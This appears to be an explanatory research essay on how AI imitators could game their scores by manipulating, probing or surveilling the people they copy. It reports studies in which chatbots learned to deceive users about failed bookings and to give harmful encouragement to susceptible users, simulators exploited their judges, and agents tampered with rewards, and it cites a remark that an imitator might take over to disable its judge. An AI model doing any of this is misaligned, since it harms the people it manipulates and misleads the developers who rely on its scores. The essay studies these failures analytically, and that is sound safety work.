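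Judging whether a system harms someone requires a baseline. On one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. It is better to compare people with how they would have changed anyway, because comparing them with how they were at the start would mean that a news service harms its readers by informing them. But someone has to estimate how they would have changed and decide what the absence of the system means.

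Manipulation is a wrong done to a person, whereas corruption, as used here, also concerns whether the person is still a good standard for the imitator. Either can happen without the other. Suppose an accountant knowingly agrees to file every expense under one of three headings, because the imitator handles those well and it saves her time. Nobody has manipulated her, but if her firm wanted a system that could do the accounts as she used to, a high score no longer shows that it has one. A system might instead trick her into dropping a bad habit that the firm never wanted it to copy. That would be manipulation, but it would make her a better standard. A reasonable test for corruption is whether the developer, knowing how the change came about, would still want the system to match the person as they are now.

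### Teachers, operators and tools

A piano teacher who plays a passage at half speed makes herself easier to imitate. The pupil benefits and may have asked her to slow down, so the pupil has both an incentive and intent. But the teacher knows what she is doing, nobody is worse off, and she can return to full speed when the pupil is ready. It would become a corruption only if an examiner mistook the slow version for the real one and passed the pupil on it.

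Machines can also influence people in this helpful way. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) studied people operating an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control. A beginner might not realize, for example, that the arm has inertia and will lag behind their gestures. The system learns from demonstrations how people's ideas about the arm change with what they see, then plans movements to change those ideas in ways that increase its reward. In a study with real operators, it could help people get better at operating the arm.

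This system has an incentive to change the person and plans how to do it. Its planning model also assumes that people don't take the robot's actions into account, which covers cases where they don't know it is guiding them. The system could therefore meet three of the four criteria for manipulation, even though it leaves the operator with a more accurate understanding of the arm. If another system were learning to imitate the operator, its score might well rise because the operator's movements had become smoother, but the operator would also have become a better example to imitate.

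Some researchers have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. Carroll and colleagues object that a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn more would then count as manipulative, even though it is useless unless it changes what students believe. People can also ask to be influenced, as when someone wants a recommender system to get them to study more maths.

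Adapting to ordinary tools can make people a worse standard for imitation, even when nobody and no system is trying to change them. People learn to speak clearly to dictation software and to type keywords into a search engine where they would ask a colleague a full question. This is hard to call manipulation, because the change usually isn't planned, the users mostly know they are doing it, and it does them little harm. But careful dictation differs from ordinary speech, so a developer who wanted to imitate ordinary speech and tested the imitator only on dictation would get a misleadingly good score.

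### Meeting halfway

The person may also choose to be easy to imitate. Christiano based a training method on this idea, described on Arbital as "meeting halfway". He worried about AI systems that could manipulate a user but couldn't yet imitate one. He thought this combination likely because practical systems are strong in some respects and subhuman in others.

The players are again Hugh (the human), Arthur (the learning program) and Eva (the judge), but this time Hugh tries to fool Eva too. The game goes like this:

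- Hugh always completes the task, such as writing a clear explanation of something, and within that limit tries to make Eva think that he is Arthur.
- Arthur knows nothing about the task and tries to make Eva think that he is Hugh.
- Eva tries to tell them apart, and is good enough to learn the difference between success and failure at the task.

Play continues until someone is stuck. If Eva can't tell the two apart, Arthur must be succeeding, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva would notice a failure. Otherwise, Eva has found a rule that divides the ways of doing the task into "Hugh" ways and "Arthur" ways, and neither player can learn to succeed in a way that she attributes to the other.

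Arthur can therefore learn the tasks that both players can complete in ways Eva can't distinguish, which Christiano calls the intersection of the two players. The intersection may be much weaker than either player alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it contains no way of moving at all. Christiano hoped to build up from there by using each trained system to help train the next, but he was less certain this would work than he was about a related method that relies on human approval.

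Hugh also has to understand what gives him away. Christiano suggested that Eva could explain her judgements, use a model simple enough for Hugh to inspect, or give him detailed feedback so that he can learn by trial and error.

Of the changes discussed so far, this one is perhaps the least clearly a corruption, because Hugh knows about it, has chosen it, and can judge its drawbacks for himself. The rule that he must always complete the task also excludes the outcome in which both players do nothing, unless doing nothing completes the task. But Hugh is still acting unnaturally, so a high score shows that Arthur can do the task in an accommodating way, not that he can copy Hugh's usual behaviour. That may be enough for a developer who only wants the task done.

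Arthur may still influence Hugh even if Hugh never sees Arthur's action before choosing his own. Eva learns from Arthur's past work, and Hugh adjusts to Eva. If Arthur planned across many rounds, he could stick to a style that suited him and wait for Hugh to adopt it. Christiano's detailed version has Arthur maximize only the payoff of the current round, which should remove his incentive to do this.

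### Evidence that people become more predictable

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a study of predictive text. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked 109 people to caption 12 photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. For a third of the captions, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another third, it showed them only when its prediction model was confident, and for the rest it showed none.

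The researchers called a word predictable if it was among the model's three suggestions before the writer had typed its first letter. They applied the same test to captions written with the suggestions hidden. Those captions had an average of 6.69 unpredictable words, compared with 5.55 when suggestions were always visible. The share of predictable words rose from 55 to 61 per cent. The model was the same throughout, so the better predictions came from a change in how people wrote.

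Arnold and colleagues suggest two mechanisms. Writers may accept a suggested word in place of a more specific one, such as "man" for "hitter". They may also skip a word, as when someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" suggested and leaves out "green". Captions written with suggestions always visible contained fewer colour words, although the researchers looked for this only after seeing the data. The captions were about a sentence long, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone kept writing more predictably once the suggestions were gone. They don't claim that commercial keyboards have an effect of the same size.

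Research on language models gives some evidence of a more lasting effect. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told it which of two synonyms to use, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61 per cent of the time and the alternative 17 per cent. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent.

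The chatbot in this experiment could make people more predictable without making them more alike. Some participants heard "mug" and others heard "cup", so the group could have kept all its variety. But anyone who knew which word a participant had heard could better guess what they would say next, and a chatbot has a record of its own words.

Outside the laboratory, Yakura and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation from 824,634 podcast episodes. They estimated how often people would have used a word without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose popularity had followed a similar course before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve", a word early versions of ChatGPT favoured, was about 44 per cent more common in science and technology podcasts than estimated. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less, though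 only 13 of the increases and 2 of the decreases were statistically credible.

"Delve" then fell to 15 per cent below the estimate. The decline began around the time a newer model became free to use and the public was learning to recognize the word as a sign of AI writing. If people dropped the word because they had noticed the influence, the effect depended partly on people not noticing it. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed more common.

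Studies of writing mostly measure how similar different people's work is, rather than how regular each person is. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) defines homogenization as a loss of diversity across different people's work, which need not make any one person more regular. A 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He, described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), found that argumentative essays people wrote with a model trained on human feedback were more similar to one another and less varied in words and content. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models left the core content intact but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

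If everyone's writing converges, a model that knows the common style will predict each person better without knowing anything about them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reviews evidence of this convergence, even among people using models from different companies, and suggests that writing assistants may gradually narrow the styles people use. There is some doubt about the measurements because, according to the title of another paper, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), a common measure of similarity is sensitive to text length. That matters because writing aids can change length as well as style, as the shorter captions in the keyboard study show.

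All of these studies show influence, but none shows a system trying to influence people. The keyboard's model had learned from a fixed set of captions and was not rewarded when writers followed its suggestions. The researchers chose the chatbot's synonyms, and no AI made the predictions about the boxes. The studies support the assumption that a system's output can make people easier to predict, which must be true for an imitator to raise its score by influencing them. They don't show whether it would learn to do so.

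People can also become harder to predict, especially when being predictable puts them at a disadvantage. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026), a study of rock-paper-scissors, suggests that people can make more random choices when playing against another person than when alone or against a non-human opponent, because each player notices and responds to the other's habits. Some of the people playing tag against RILI and LILI also kept changing direction to throw off their pursuer.

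## Probing and watching the person

An imitator can also raise its score by finding out more about the person, without changing them. Someone who looks unpredictable may have regular habits that the imitator hasn't discovered yet. The imitator is supposed to learn those habits, but its score doesn't depend on whether it learns them by asking the person or by using a hidden camera.

### Two types of person

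Suppose the person is one of two types. One type picks A 90 per cent of the time, the other picks B 90 per cent of the time, and the imitator has no information about which type the person is. Either choice will then match the person's half the time on average. If a test reveals the person's type, the imitator can match them 90 per cent of the time by always picking the option they favour.

In the earlier A/B example, the imitator made the same gain by pushing an evenly divided person towards A, with the best expected log loss falling from 0.693 to 0.325 nats in both cases. A developer who saw only the scores couldn't tell whether the imitator had altered the person or just found out who they were. They could tell from the person's earlier choices, because someone of the first type would have been picking A 90 per cent of the time all along.

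Scoring only the divergence would still leave an incentive to run the test, because the test eliminates the 0.368 nats of divergence between the imitator's 50/50 guess and the person's real habits. The other 0.325 nats of the loss are the person's own entropy, which the test doesn't change. A judge score also rewards the test, because a judge who knows the person's habits can often spot an imitator that still guesses 50/50.

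The imitator may not need a test, though, because it can learn from the person's ordinary choices. After seeing one choice, it can predict the same option again and be right 82 per cent of the time, and after three choices it can be right about 88 per cent. If running the test means losing its score in the first round, the imitator gives up 0.5 and gains only 0.225 over all later rounds compared with just watching. Watching wouldn't help with the evenly divided person, whose next choice can't be predicted from past ones.

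Testing a person is more useful when different types of people would otherwise behave alike. *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) gives the example of a robot car that has to move into a lane where a person is driving. If the robot car waits, the driver keeps the same speed and the car learns nothing. If it starts to move over, a conservative driver slows down, while an aggressive one may accelerate.

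Their ideal robot plans to maximize its expected driving reward, now and later, taking into account what it will learn along the way. It gets no reward for information itself, but it will still probe if knowing the driver's type would raise its later driving reward enough. Finding this ideal plan takes too much computation, so the researchers approximated it by adding a bonus for actions likely to change the robot's beliefs about the driver. An imitator that planned ahead to raise a live matching score would have the same reason to probe the person it imitates.

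### From asking to provoking

Asking is usually the least intrusive way to learn about someone, because they know they are giving information and can refuse. Questions can still do harm if there are too many or if their purpose is hidden.

An imitator can also arrange a situation in which the person's next action will be revealing. To find out whether a shopper cares more about price or reviews, it could show them a cheap pair of headphones with bad reviews next to an expensive pair with good ones. The shopper is free to choose either, and the harm is probably slight. But they may not know the choice is a test, in which case they haven't agreed to take it.

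Surveillance, which Filan mentioned in his comment on imitation, can collect information without the person doing anything unusual. Someone can agree to it, for example by installing a program that learns from their screen. Without that agreement, they lose control over what they reveal, and so does anyone else in view. Even someone who agrees to be watched may not have agreed to every conclusion a system draws. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) mentions that a robot could identify signs of autism from a person's actions, which many people would consider private medical information.

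Provoking someone under stress is the most intrusive of these methods, because the probe itself can hurt them. Chen and colleagues collected data from ten licensed drivers in a simulator, who reported feeling unsafe when the other car changed lanes very close to them. Because people might not like such probing, the researchers multiplied the robot's bonus for exploring by the probability that a careful human driver would do the same thing in that situation. This discourages dangerous probes, but one could still be worthwhile if it raised the driving reward enough, because the multiplier applies only to the bonus.

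This order is only a rough guide. A hidden camera in someone's bedroom is worse than a mild provocation they have agreed to. An imitation score doesn't measure intrusiveness, though it may penalize an intrusive act as a mismatch if the imitated person would never do it. Secret surveillance can avoid that penalty if the developer scores only the imitator's visible actions.

A probe can also change the person. A driver cut off by a robot car may become warier of robot cars, and an employee who discovers a camera may start following the rules. If these changes make the person easier to predict, the imitator gains from the change as well as the information.

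Systems that probe people often can't detect when the probing changes a person's behaviour, because their designers assume that the person stays the same. Chen and colleagues assume that a driver's intention stays fixed during an interaction. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), which reports that a simulated car did better by probing a driver than by learning passively, also uses a fixed model of the human. If a polite driver became aggressive because a robot cut in, a system built on this assumption would tend to infer that the driver had been aggressive from the start.

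### Robots that make people reveal their goals

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built robots that steer people into situations where their actions reveal their goals, so that the robots can work out those goals without relying on conversation. Someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether to use milk or water, and answering a question about every step would be tiresome.

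The robot starts with a list of goals the person might have and, for each goal, several ways they might pursue it. For any state s of the shared task, it predicts what the person would do next under each goal and adds up the disagreements:

M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ, πⱼ), summed over every pair of goals i and j

Here πᵢ gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if they have goal i, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If M(s) is above a chosen threshold, the researchers call s a critical decision point. In the two-type example, any choice between A and B could be one. If the person would take the same next action under every goal, M(s) is zero and the robot learns nothing about the goal by watching.

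Before each move, the robot simulates several turns by itself and the person. It scores each possible future on how well the task would be going and how much it would reveal about the person, then takes the first step towards the best one. After the person responds, it updates its beliefs and plans again.

The researchers tested this on a cooking task in which a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which one. Some dishes, such as salad and stew, share many ingredients. If the robot keeps fetching ingredients without putting any into the bowl or the pan, the person has to make the move that reveals the dish.

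In simulation, a recipe took an average of 18.7 steps if every step was useful. The new method added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for an earlier method that concentrated on gaining information and 11.0 for one that updated its estimates but didn't seek out revealing situations. The information-seeking method wasted steps on actions that didn't suit the dish, such as fetching an onion for a smoothie. Better probes, such as fetching a spoon, would be useful for many dishes. They would be hard to recognise as probes because they look like ordinary help.

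The second task was hide-and-seek between two small wheeled robots, with a human or a simulated human controlling the hider. The seeker let the hider see it, which drove the hider towards a critical decision point. The seeker then moved out of sight, so the hider went back to its planned route and revealed where it was going. In simulation, a seeker that simply tried to get close kept triggering evasive moves, which made its estimate of the hider's plan less accurate.

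On the real robots, the researchers ran five trials for each of six hiding strategies. Their method caught the hider in an average of 27 steps. A seeker that explored at random took 39 more steps, and one that tried to get close took 24 more.

Ghose and colleagues did not report recruiting participants for either task. Programs played the human in simulation, and one of the researchers did so with the real robots. The method assumes that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. The results are therefore good evidence that steering helps when the robot already knows the possible goals, but they provide little evidence about whether ordinary people would notice it, resent it or change their plans. The researchers also programmed the planner to prefer situations that reveal the person's goal, so the robots didn't discover the strategy through a reward for matching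 people.

### An imitator that asks when it is uncertain

An imitator can also learn by letting the person take over when it is unsure what they would do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that does this with a probability set by its uncertainty. They call the imitated person the demonstrator. The algorithm works like this:

1. The imitator keeps a collection of models of the demonstrator. Each has a weight, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicted the demonstrator's past choices.
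2. It ranks the models by weight. It takes a model seriously if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the developer chooses.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these serious models gives to the demonstrator taking it. The imitator takes the action with that probability.
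4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action, and updates the weights afterwards.

The two-type example has two models with equal weight. The lowest probability either model gives each option is 0.1, so the imitator picks A 10 per cent of the time, picks B 10 per cent of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 80 per cent of the time. If α is 0.01, it keeps both models until the demonstrator has picked one option three more times than the other. It then drops the less likely model and imitates the demonstrator without asking again. This takes fewer than four questions on average, and the imitator settles on the wrong type only about once in 730 runs.

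The theorem on declining queries sets a limit on how much the imitator will ask over its whole lifetime:

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions and w is the weight that the true model of the demonstrator had at the start. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking altogether. The theorem is not a practical estimate of the number of questions. In the two-type example, the limit is 120 million, while the expected sum is about 2.4.

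Cohen and colleagues also simulated an assistant to a travel agent with very fussy clients. The assistant had about half a million models of how the agent chose restaurants. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it consulted the agent an average of about 487 times. Clients would leave if their recommendations stopped matching their tastes, but none left in any of the 20 runs.

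These results assume that the true model of the demonstrator is in the collection, which the researchers admit is often unrealistic for a human. The developer also has to set α well below w without knowing w, because the probability that the imitator always takes the true model seriously is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − α/w. In the two-type example, this lower bound is 98 per cent.

By a further theorem, an event that would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, as long as the imitator still gives substantial weight to the true model. The theorem assumes that the demonstrator and their surroundings respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Someone who trusts a machine's decisions less than their own would break this assumption. The theorem's upper limit on the event's probability also falls slowly as the event becomes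 rarer, so it can be much higher than the probability with the demonstrator in charge.

### Whether it still pays to probe

Cohen and colleagues' design gives the imitator no reward for unsanctioned probing. The imitator doesn't choose actions to maximize a score, and its rule for acting has no term for what an action would reveal. As long as the true model of the demonstrator is among those it treats as plausible, it is never more likely to choose an action itself than the demonstrator would be. So if the demonstrator would never hide a microphone in a colleague's office, the imitator will never choose to hide one, however much it would learn.

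An imitator may still probe people if the demonstrator does. If a salesperson tests how high a price customers will accept, a system imitating that salesperson will learn to do the same. And if the imitator's collection of models doesn't include the true one, it may misjudge what the demonstrator would do, including how they would seek information.

Asking could also change the demonstrator. The models can represent someone whose behaviour depends on everything that has happened so far, so the imitator may learn to copy the changed person. But its rule gives it no reason to cause the change.

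That would no longer be true if a developer trained a system to match the demonstrator while asking as few questions as possible. The system could then score higher by spying on the demonstrator instead of asking some of its questions.

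## How this differs from ordinary reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developer meant the score to measure. An imitator can do this without affecting the person. It can fool the judge or interfere with the machinery that produces the score, or the score can favour the wrong behaviour. If the imitator instead corrupts the person, it changes them and then copies the changed person accurately. The developer can't tell from a high score alone which of these has happened, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

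### Fooling the judge

The developers of Turing-RL, Wang and colleagues, had to guard against a model that exploits its judge. The judge, a language model, sees a user's history and two replies to the same message, one from the real user and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1, if it thinks the real user's reply is the human one, to 7, if it thinks the simulator's is. The simulator's reward is

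reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

Scores of 5, 6 and 7 therefore all earn 0.667. Wang and colleagues added this cap because a reply that looks much more human than a real human's is probably exploiting a weakness in the judge. They report that they saw this kind of reward hacking in their preliminary experiments.

The cap weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. A judge is as likely to favour a perfect copy as the original, so a perfect copy averages a score of 4 and earns at most 0.5. A simulator that looks slightly more human than the real person, and so gets a 5 every time, can still earn 0.667.

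The researchers evaluated the simulator with a different language model and with 360 people to check that it hadn't just learned the preferences of one judge. Each person saw a user's history and two replies, and picked the one they thought the real user had written. In conversations with chatbots, people picked Turing-RL's reply 57 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the same model before reinforcement learning. On Reddit threads, the figures were 50 and 41 per cent.

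The improvement carried over to judges that played no part in training, which is good evidence that Turing-RL did more than learn the blind spots of one model. But its score of 57 per cent, with a margin of error of 5 points, is higher than a perfect copy would get. People apparently found something in its replies more human than the real users' replies. In one of the paper's examples, the real user changed the subject, as people often do with chatbots, while Turing-RL asked a plausible follow-up question. If people tend to find the follow-up more convincing, a simulator can win more often by departing from what the user does.

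### Interfering with the scoring machinery

An imitator with access to the computer that calculates its score could get a high score without resembling the person at all, by editing the results or replacing the judge with a program that always returns 7.

Michael Cohen, who later helped design the imitator that asks when it is uncertain, raised an extreme version of this in a comment on Christiano's "meeting halfway" game. He wrote that the imitator has an incentive to take over the world to shut off the judge. He then qualified this by saying he had treated the imitator as too much of an agent. In current versions of this kind of training, the judge affects the imitator only through the adjustments training makes to it, and the imitator has no belief that the judge's output depends on the state of the world. Cohen thought the incentive might reappear with some kinds of judge, but he wasn't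 sure.

### When the best available copy is the wrong behaviour

Christiano's block-stacking robot, described in the Arbital post *Against mimicry*, shows how an imitation score can go wrong without deception or interference. A human successfully stacks some blocks 95 per cent of the time, taking about three seconds. In the other 5 per cent of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock the pile over almost exactly as the human does.

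A robot that stacks slowly never matches the human, while one that always fails matches 5 per cent of the time, the highest rate the robot can get. Scoring by a judge gives the same ranking. A judge who watched one attempt and had to say whether it was the human's or the robot's would be right every time if the robot stacked slowly, but 97.5 per cent of the time if it always failed.

Christiano pointed out that the developer wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully, which the human never does. Cohen replied that a good predictor would learn as much of the human's behaviour as it could, and that wanting it to solve the task in its own way amounts to wanting a more capable kind of safe system. This is a fair defence of imitation as a cautious choice, but it doesn't help a developer who needs the blocks stacked.

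The robot would fail in the same way if the developer used a fixed recording of the human. The robot hasn't influenced anyone, and nothing is wrong with the recording or the calculation.

### Changing the person

Suppose the robot now works beside the human, and the developer scores it on whether its attempts turn out like the human's. The robot gets the human into a careless habit, so the human's pile collapses 90 per cent of the time. If the robot always fails, it matches the human 90 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

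The robot really matches the human, but only because the human has become worse at stacking blocks. The robot hasn't fooled a judge or altered the scoring program.

### A test that separates them

A developer can isolate this failure by asking whether the imitator would still score well against the person as they would have been without its influence. This test uses the same scoring method and replaces only the person. The robot's match rate would fall from 90 per cent back to 5. In the A/B example, if an imitator pushed an evenly divided person towards A and then always picked A, its score would fall from 0.9 to 0.5. If it instead predicted a 90 per cent chance of A, its expected log loss would rise from 0.325 to 1.204 nats.

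The other failures would still occur under this test. A trick that exploits a judge's blind spot doesn't depend on any change in the person, and a rigged scoring program gives full marks whoever the person is. In Christiano's original example, however, the robot's score can't change if the human hasn't changed.

To check for reward hacking, developers might bring in a fresh judge, collect a new sample of the person's behaviour, and compare it with the imitator's output again. This can expose an imitator that fooled the old judge, because its output still differs from what the person does and a judge without the same blind spot can see the difference. But the check fails if the imitator has changed the person to match its output, since any new sample comes from the changed person and only confirms that the imitator is accurate.

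| What happened | Fresh judge and a new sample | Original scoring, person as they would have been |
|---|---|---|
| The imitator fooled the judge | Score falls | Score stays high |
| The imitator interfered with the scoring machinery | Score falls | Score stays high |
| The score favours the wrong behaviour | No change | No change |
| The imitator changed the person | Score stays high | Score falls |

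A recording of the person from before the imitator started is more useful here than a newer one, because it can't contain the imitator's influence. But people also change for reasons unrelated to the imitator. If a shopper has a baby and starts buying nappies, an imitator that accurately reflects her new habits will do badly against last year's recording. The test needs to compare the imitator with what she would be doing now without its influence, which nobody can observe directly.

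The test also distinguishes changing a person from finding out about them. An imitator that discovers which of two types someone belongs to would score just as well against the uninfluenced person, as long as finding out didn't change them. But the test would flag a piano teacher slowing down for her pupil, although nothing has gone wrong. A drop in the score shows that the imitator benefited from influencing the person, and the developer still has to decide whether the change made the person a worse standard.

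### Where corruption fits among kinds of reward tampering

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. The definition excludes "gaming", where the agent exploits a flaw in its reward function but leaves the process alone. Turing-RL's early reward hacking would count as gaming. The block-stacking robot's case is also outside the definition, because the problem is a badly chosen reward.

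They divide tampering into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, or the feedback that trains the rule. In their example, an agent on a small grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One setting determines whether rocks earn +1 or −1, and another does the same for diamonds. The settings wrongly favour rocks at first, but the user corrects them if the agent visits. The agent can also change each setting itself by standing on it. An agent that maximizes its reward sets both to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

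In the second kind, input tampering, the agent does not change the rule but gives it misleading information. In another version of the grid, for example, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

An imitator that forged the record of a person's actions would be tampering with the input. Changing the person seems closer to reward function tampering, because the record remains accurate. The person's behaviour determines which outputs earn a high score, so in that sense it is part of the scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues' category of tampering covers changes to people as well as software. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes, which they would count as tampering if it is true.

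Under their definition, an agent tampers with a reward function by breaking a condition the developer expected to hold for the function to be right, such as nobody altering the function's code. With a live imitation score, the condition is that the person keeps behaving as they would without pressure from the imitator. In the earlier example, persuading the accountant to use fewer headings breaks this condition, unless her firm is happy for the imitator to copy whatever she does now.

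One remedy in the paper is to have the agent evaluate all future outcomes by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by changing the function later. But such an agent may try to prevent changes if it expects its future self to follow the changed function. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as though its current function will always guide it has no reason to prevent changes, so it lets the user correct the settings and gathers diamonds. An imitator of the first kind would try to match the person as they are today, and might try to stop them from changing.

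The proofs also assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This can be roughly true of a program on a computer, but not of a person, whose habits affect the people and things around them. An imitator might therefore have an incentive to change someone's habits because of the other effects those habits have, even if the change didn't improve the match. The guarantees don't carry over to live imitation without further argument.

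Some of the other remedies give the agent no reason to distort what it learns from the user, but still leave it a reason to learn more. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this could be harmful, for instance if the agent forcefully interrogated the user. They also leave open how to choose a good reward function, so an agent with no reason to tamper could still knock over its blocks every time.

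### Chatbots that learned to target susceptible users

The nearest experiment to an imitator that changes people used approval as the reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to get positive ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training, and tried four kinds of conversation:

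- **Therapy.** Users describe a problem such as addiction or anger, and some of them want encouragement to give in to it.
- **Booking.** Users ask for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always returns an error that they can't see.
- **Advice.** Users are unsure whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication.
- **Politics.** Users ask for the chatbot's opinion in words that reveal their own.

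Another language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process with new conversations. They had generated about 130,000 conversation openings.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot told a chef recovering from heroin addiction to take a small hit before a critic's visit, and told users that failed bookings had gone through.

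In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave normally with everyone else. In one example, the researchers gave it two nearly identical profiles of a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the profile described him as open to feedback, the chatbot offered to help him find the causes of his anger. When the profile said he believed everything the chatbot told him, the chatbot encouraged him to shout more often.

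Training on extra safety data did little to prevent this, even when it made up 75 per cent of the total. It did improve the chatbot's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, which could give a developer false confidence. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and started talking users out of booking, for example by warning one that reading subtitles throughout a film festival could be tiring.

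### Objections to the experiment

The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers decided which users were susceptible and told the model playing them what to reward. They acknowledge other unrealistic features, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that consistently lead users to give better ratings. They argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this. In a blog post of the same title, they add that the number of such users probably matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris without 5 per cent of its training data being about Paris. This is a reasonable argument that targeting could happen, but it doesn't show how often it would.

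At reviewers' suggestion, Williams and colleagues also tested the objection that describing users as gullible in their profiles made them too easy to find. When they replaced the description with an arbitrary clue, a preference for red or blue, the chatbot learned to target users even faster. Targeting was harder when the opening messages held only subtle clues or none, and the chatbot had to learn from the user's next message. In those tests, half the users were susceptible, and 75 per cent of conversations with them were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

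Williams and colleagues cited a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which training on human feedback seemed to make models better at misleading real people. That support now looks weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, attribute much of Wen's evidence to bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After fixing the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll had earlier relied on Wen's results as a lead author of the targeted manipulation study with Williams.

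The experiment also provides little evidence about long-term strategies. Most conversations had one or two scored turns. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with the shorter conversations.

### Why approval is not imitation

A user's approval measures how much they like what the chatbot did, not how closely its behaviour matches theirs. The chatbots in this experiment didn't have to predict or copy anyone, so a user who became completely erratic would not have lowered their reward as long as the ratings stayed high.

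The susceptible users in the therapy conversations also wanted encouragement before the chatbot said anything. Users it had never influenced would still approve of the same reply, so comparing it against uninfluenced people would not lower its score. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" for a similar reason. They thought "tampering" suited deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in someone's values.

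The advice conversations are closer to corruption. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks of a choice, which made users more likely to make that choice, and those users then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Their later ratings would probably have been lower if they had chosen as they would have without the chatbot. This is the same pattern of influencing someone first and collecting the reward afterwards, but it took only two turns and the researchers had built in the later reward.

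Unlike the chatbot, an imitator would lower its score by urging someone to take heroin if the person it copies would never do so. But it could gain from a wider range of changes in people, because any change that made them easier to match would help it, even one they disliked, whereas the chatbot had to leave users pleased with it. An imitator would gain most from changing people who are both hard to predict and easy to influence, so a system that could identify them might well learn to treat them differently. The experiment did not test this kind of targeting, but it does make it more plausible.

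### Whether these are all one failure

All of these are examples of a badly specified objective, since the developer chose a score that can rise when the system does something the developer doesn't want. In principle, a developer could deal with corruption by scoring the imitator against the uninfluenced person. But a better formula isn't enough, because nobody can observe how that person would have behaved without the system's influence.

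The distinction still helps a developer choose a remedy. Better judges are harder for an imitator to fool, tighter security protects the scoring program, and rewarding successful stacking would fix the block-stacking robot. None of these would stop an imitator from changing the person and then accurately copying the changed person.

As systems get better at imitation, the more familiar failures could disappear while the incentive to make the person more predictable remains. A robot that could stack blocks in three seconds would have no reason to fail on purpose, and an imitator that could copy someone perfectly would have less need to fool a judge. But under log loss or exact matching, even a perfect imitator can score better if the person becomes more predictable.

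Blocking one way of raising a score can also strengthen the incentive to use another. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the chatbot experiment, Carroll (2024) compared the problem to whack-a-mole. If a developer detects and removes one manipulative behaviour but leaves the incentive in place, a subtler one may appear. Similarly, an imitator that can no longer fool its judge must either copy the person better or make that person easier to copy.

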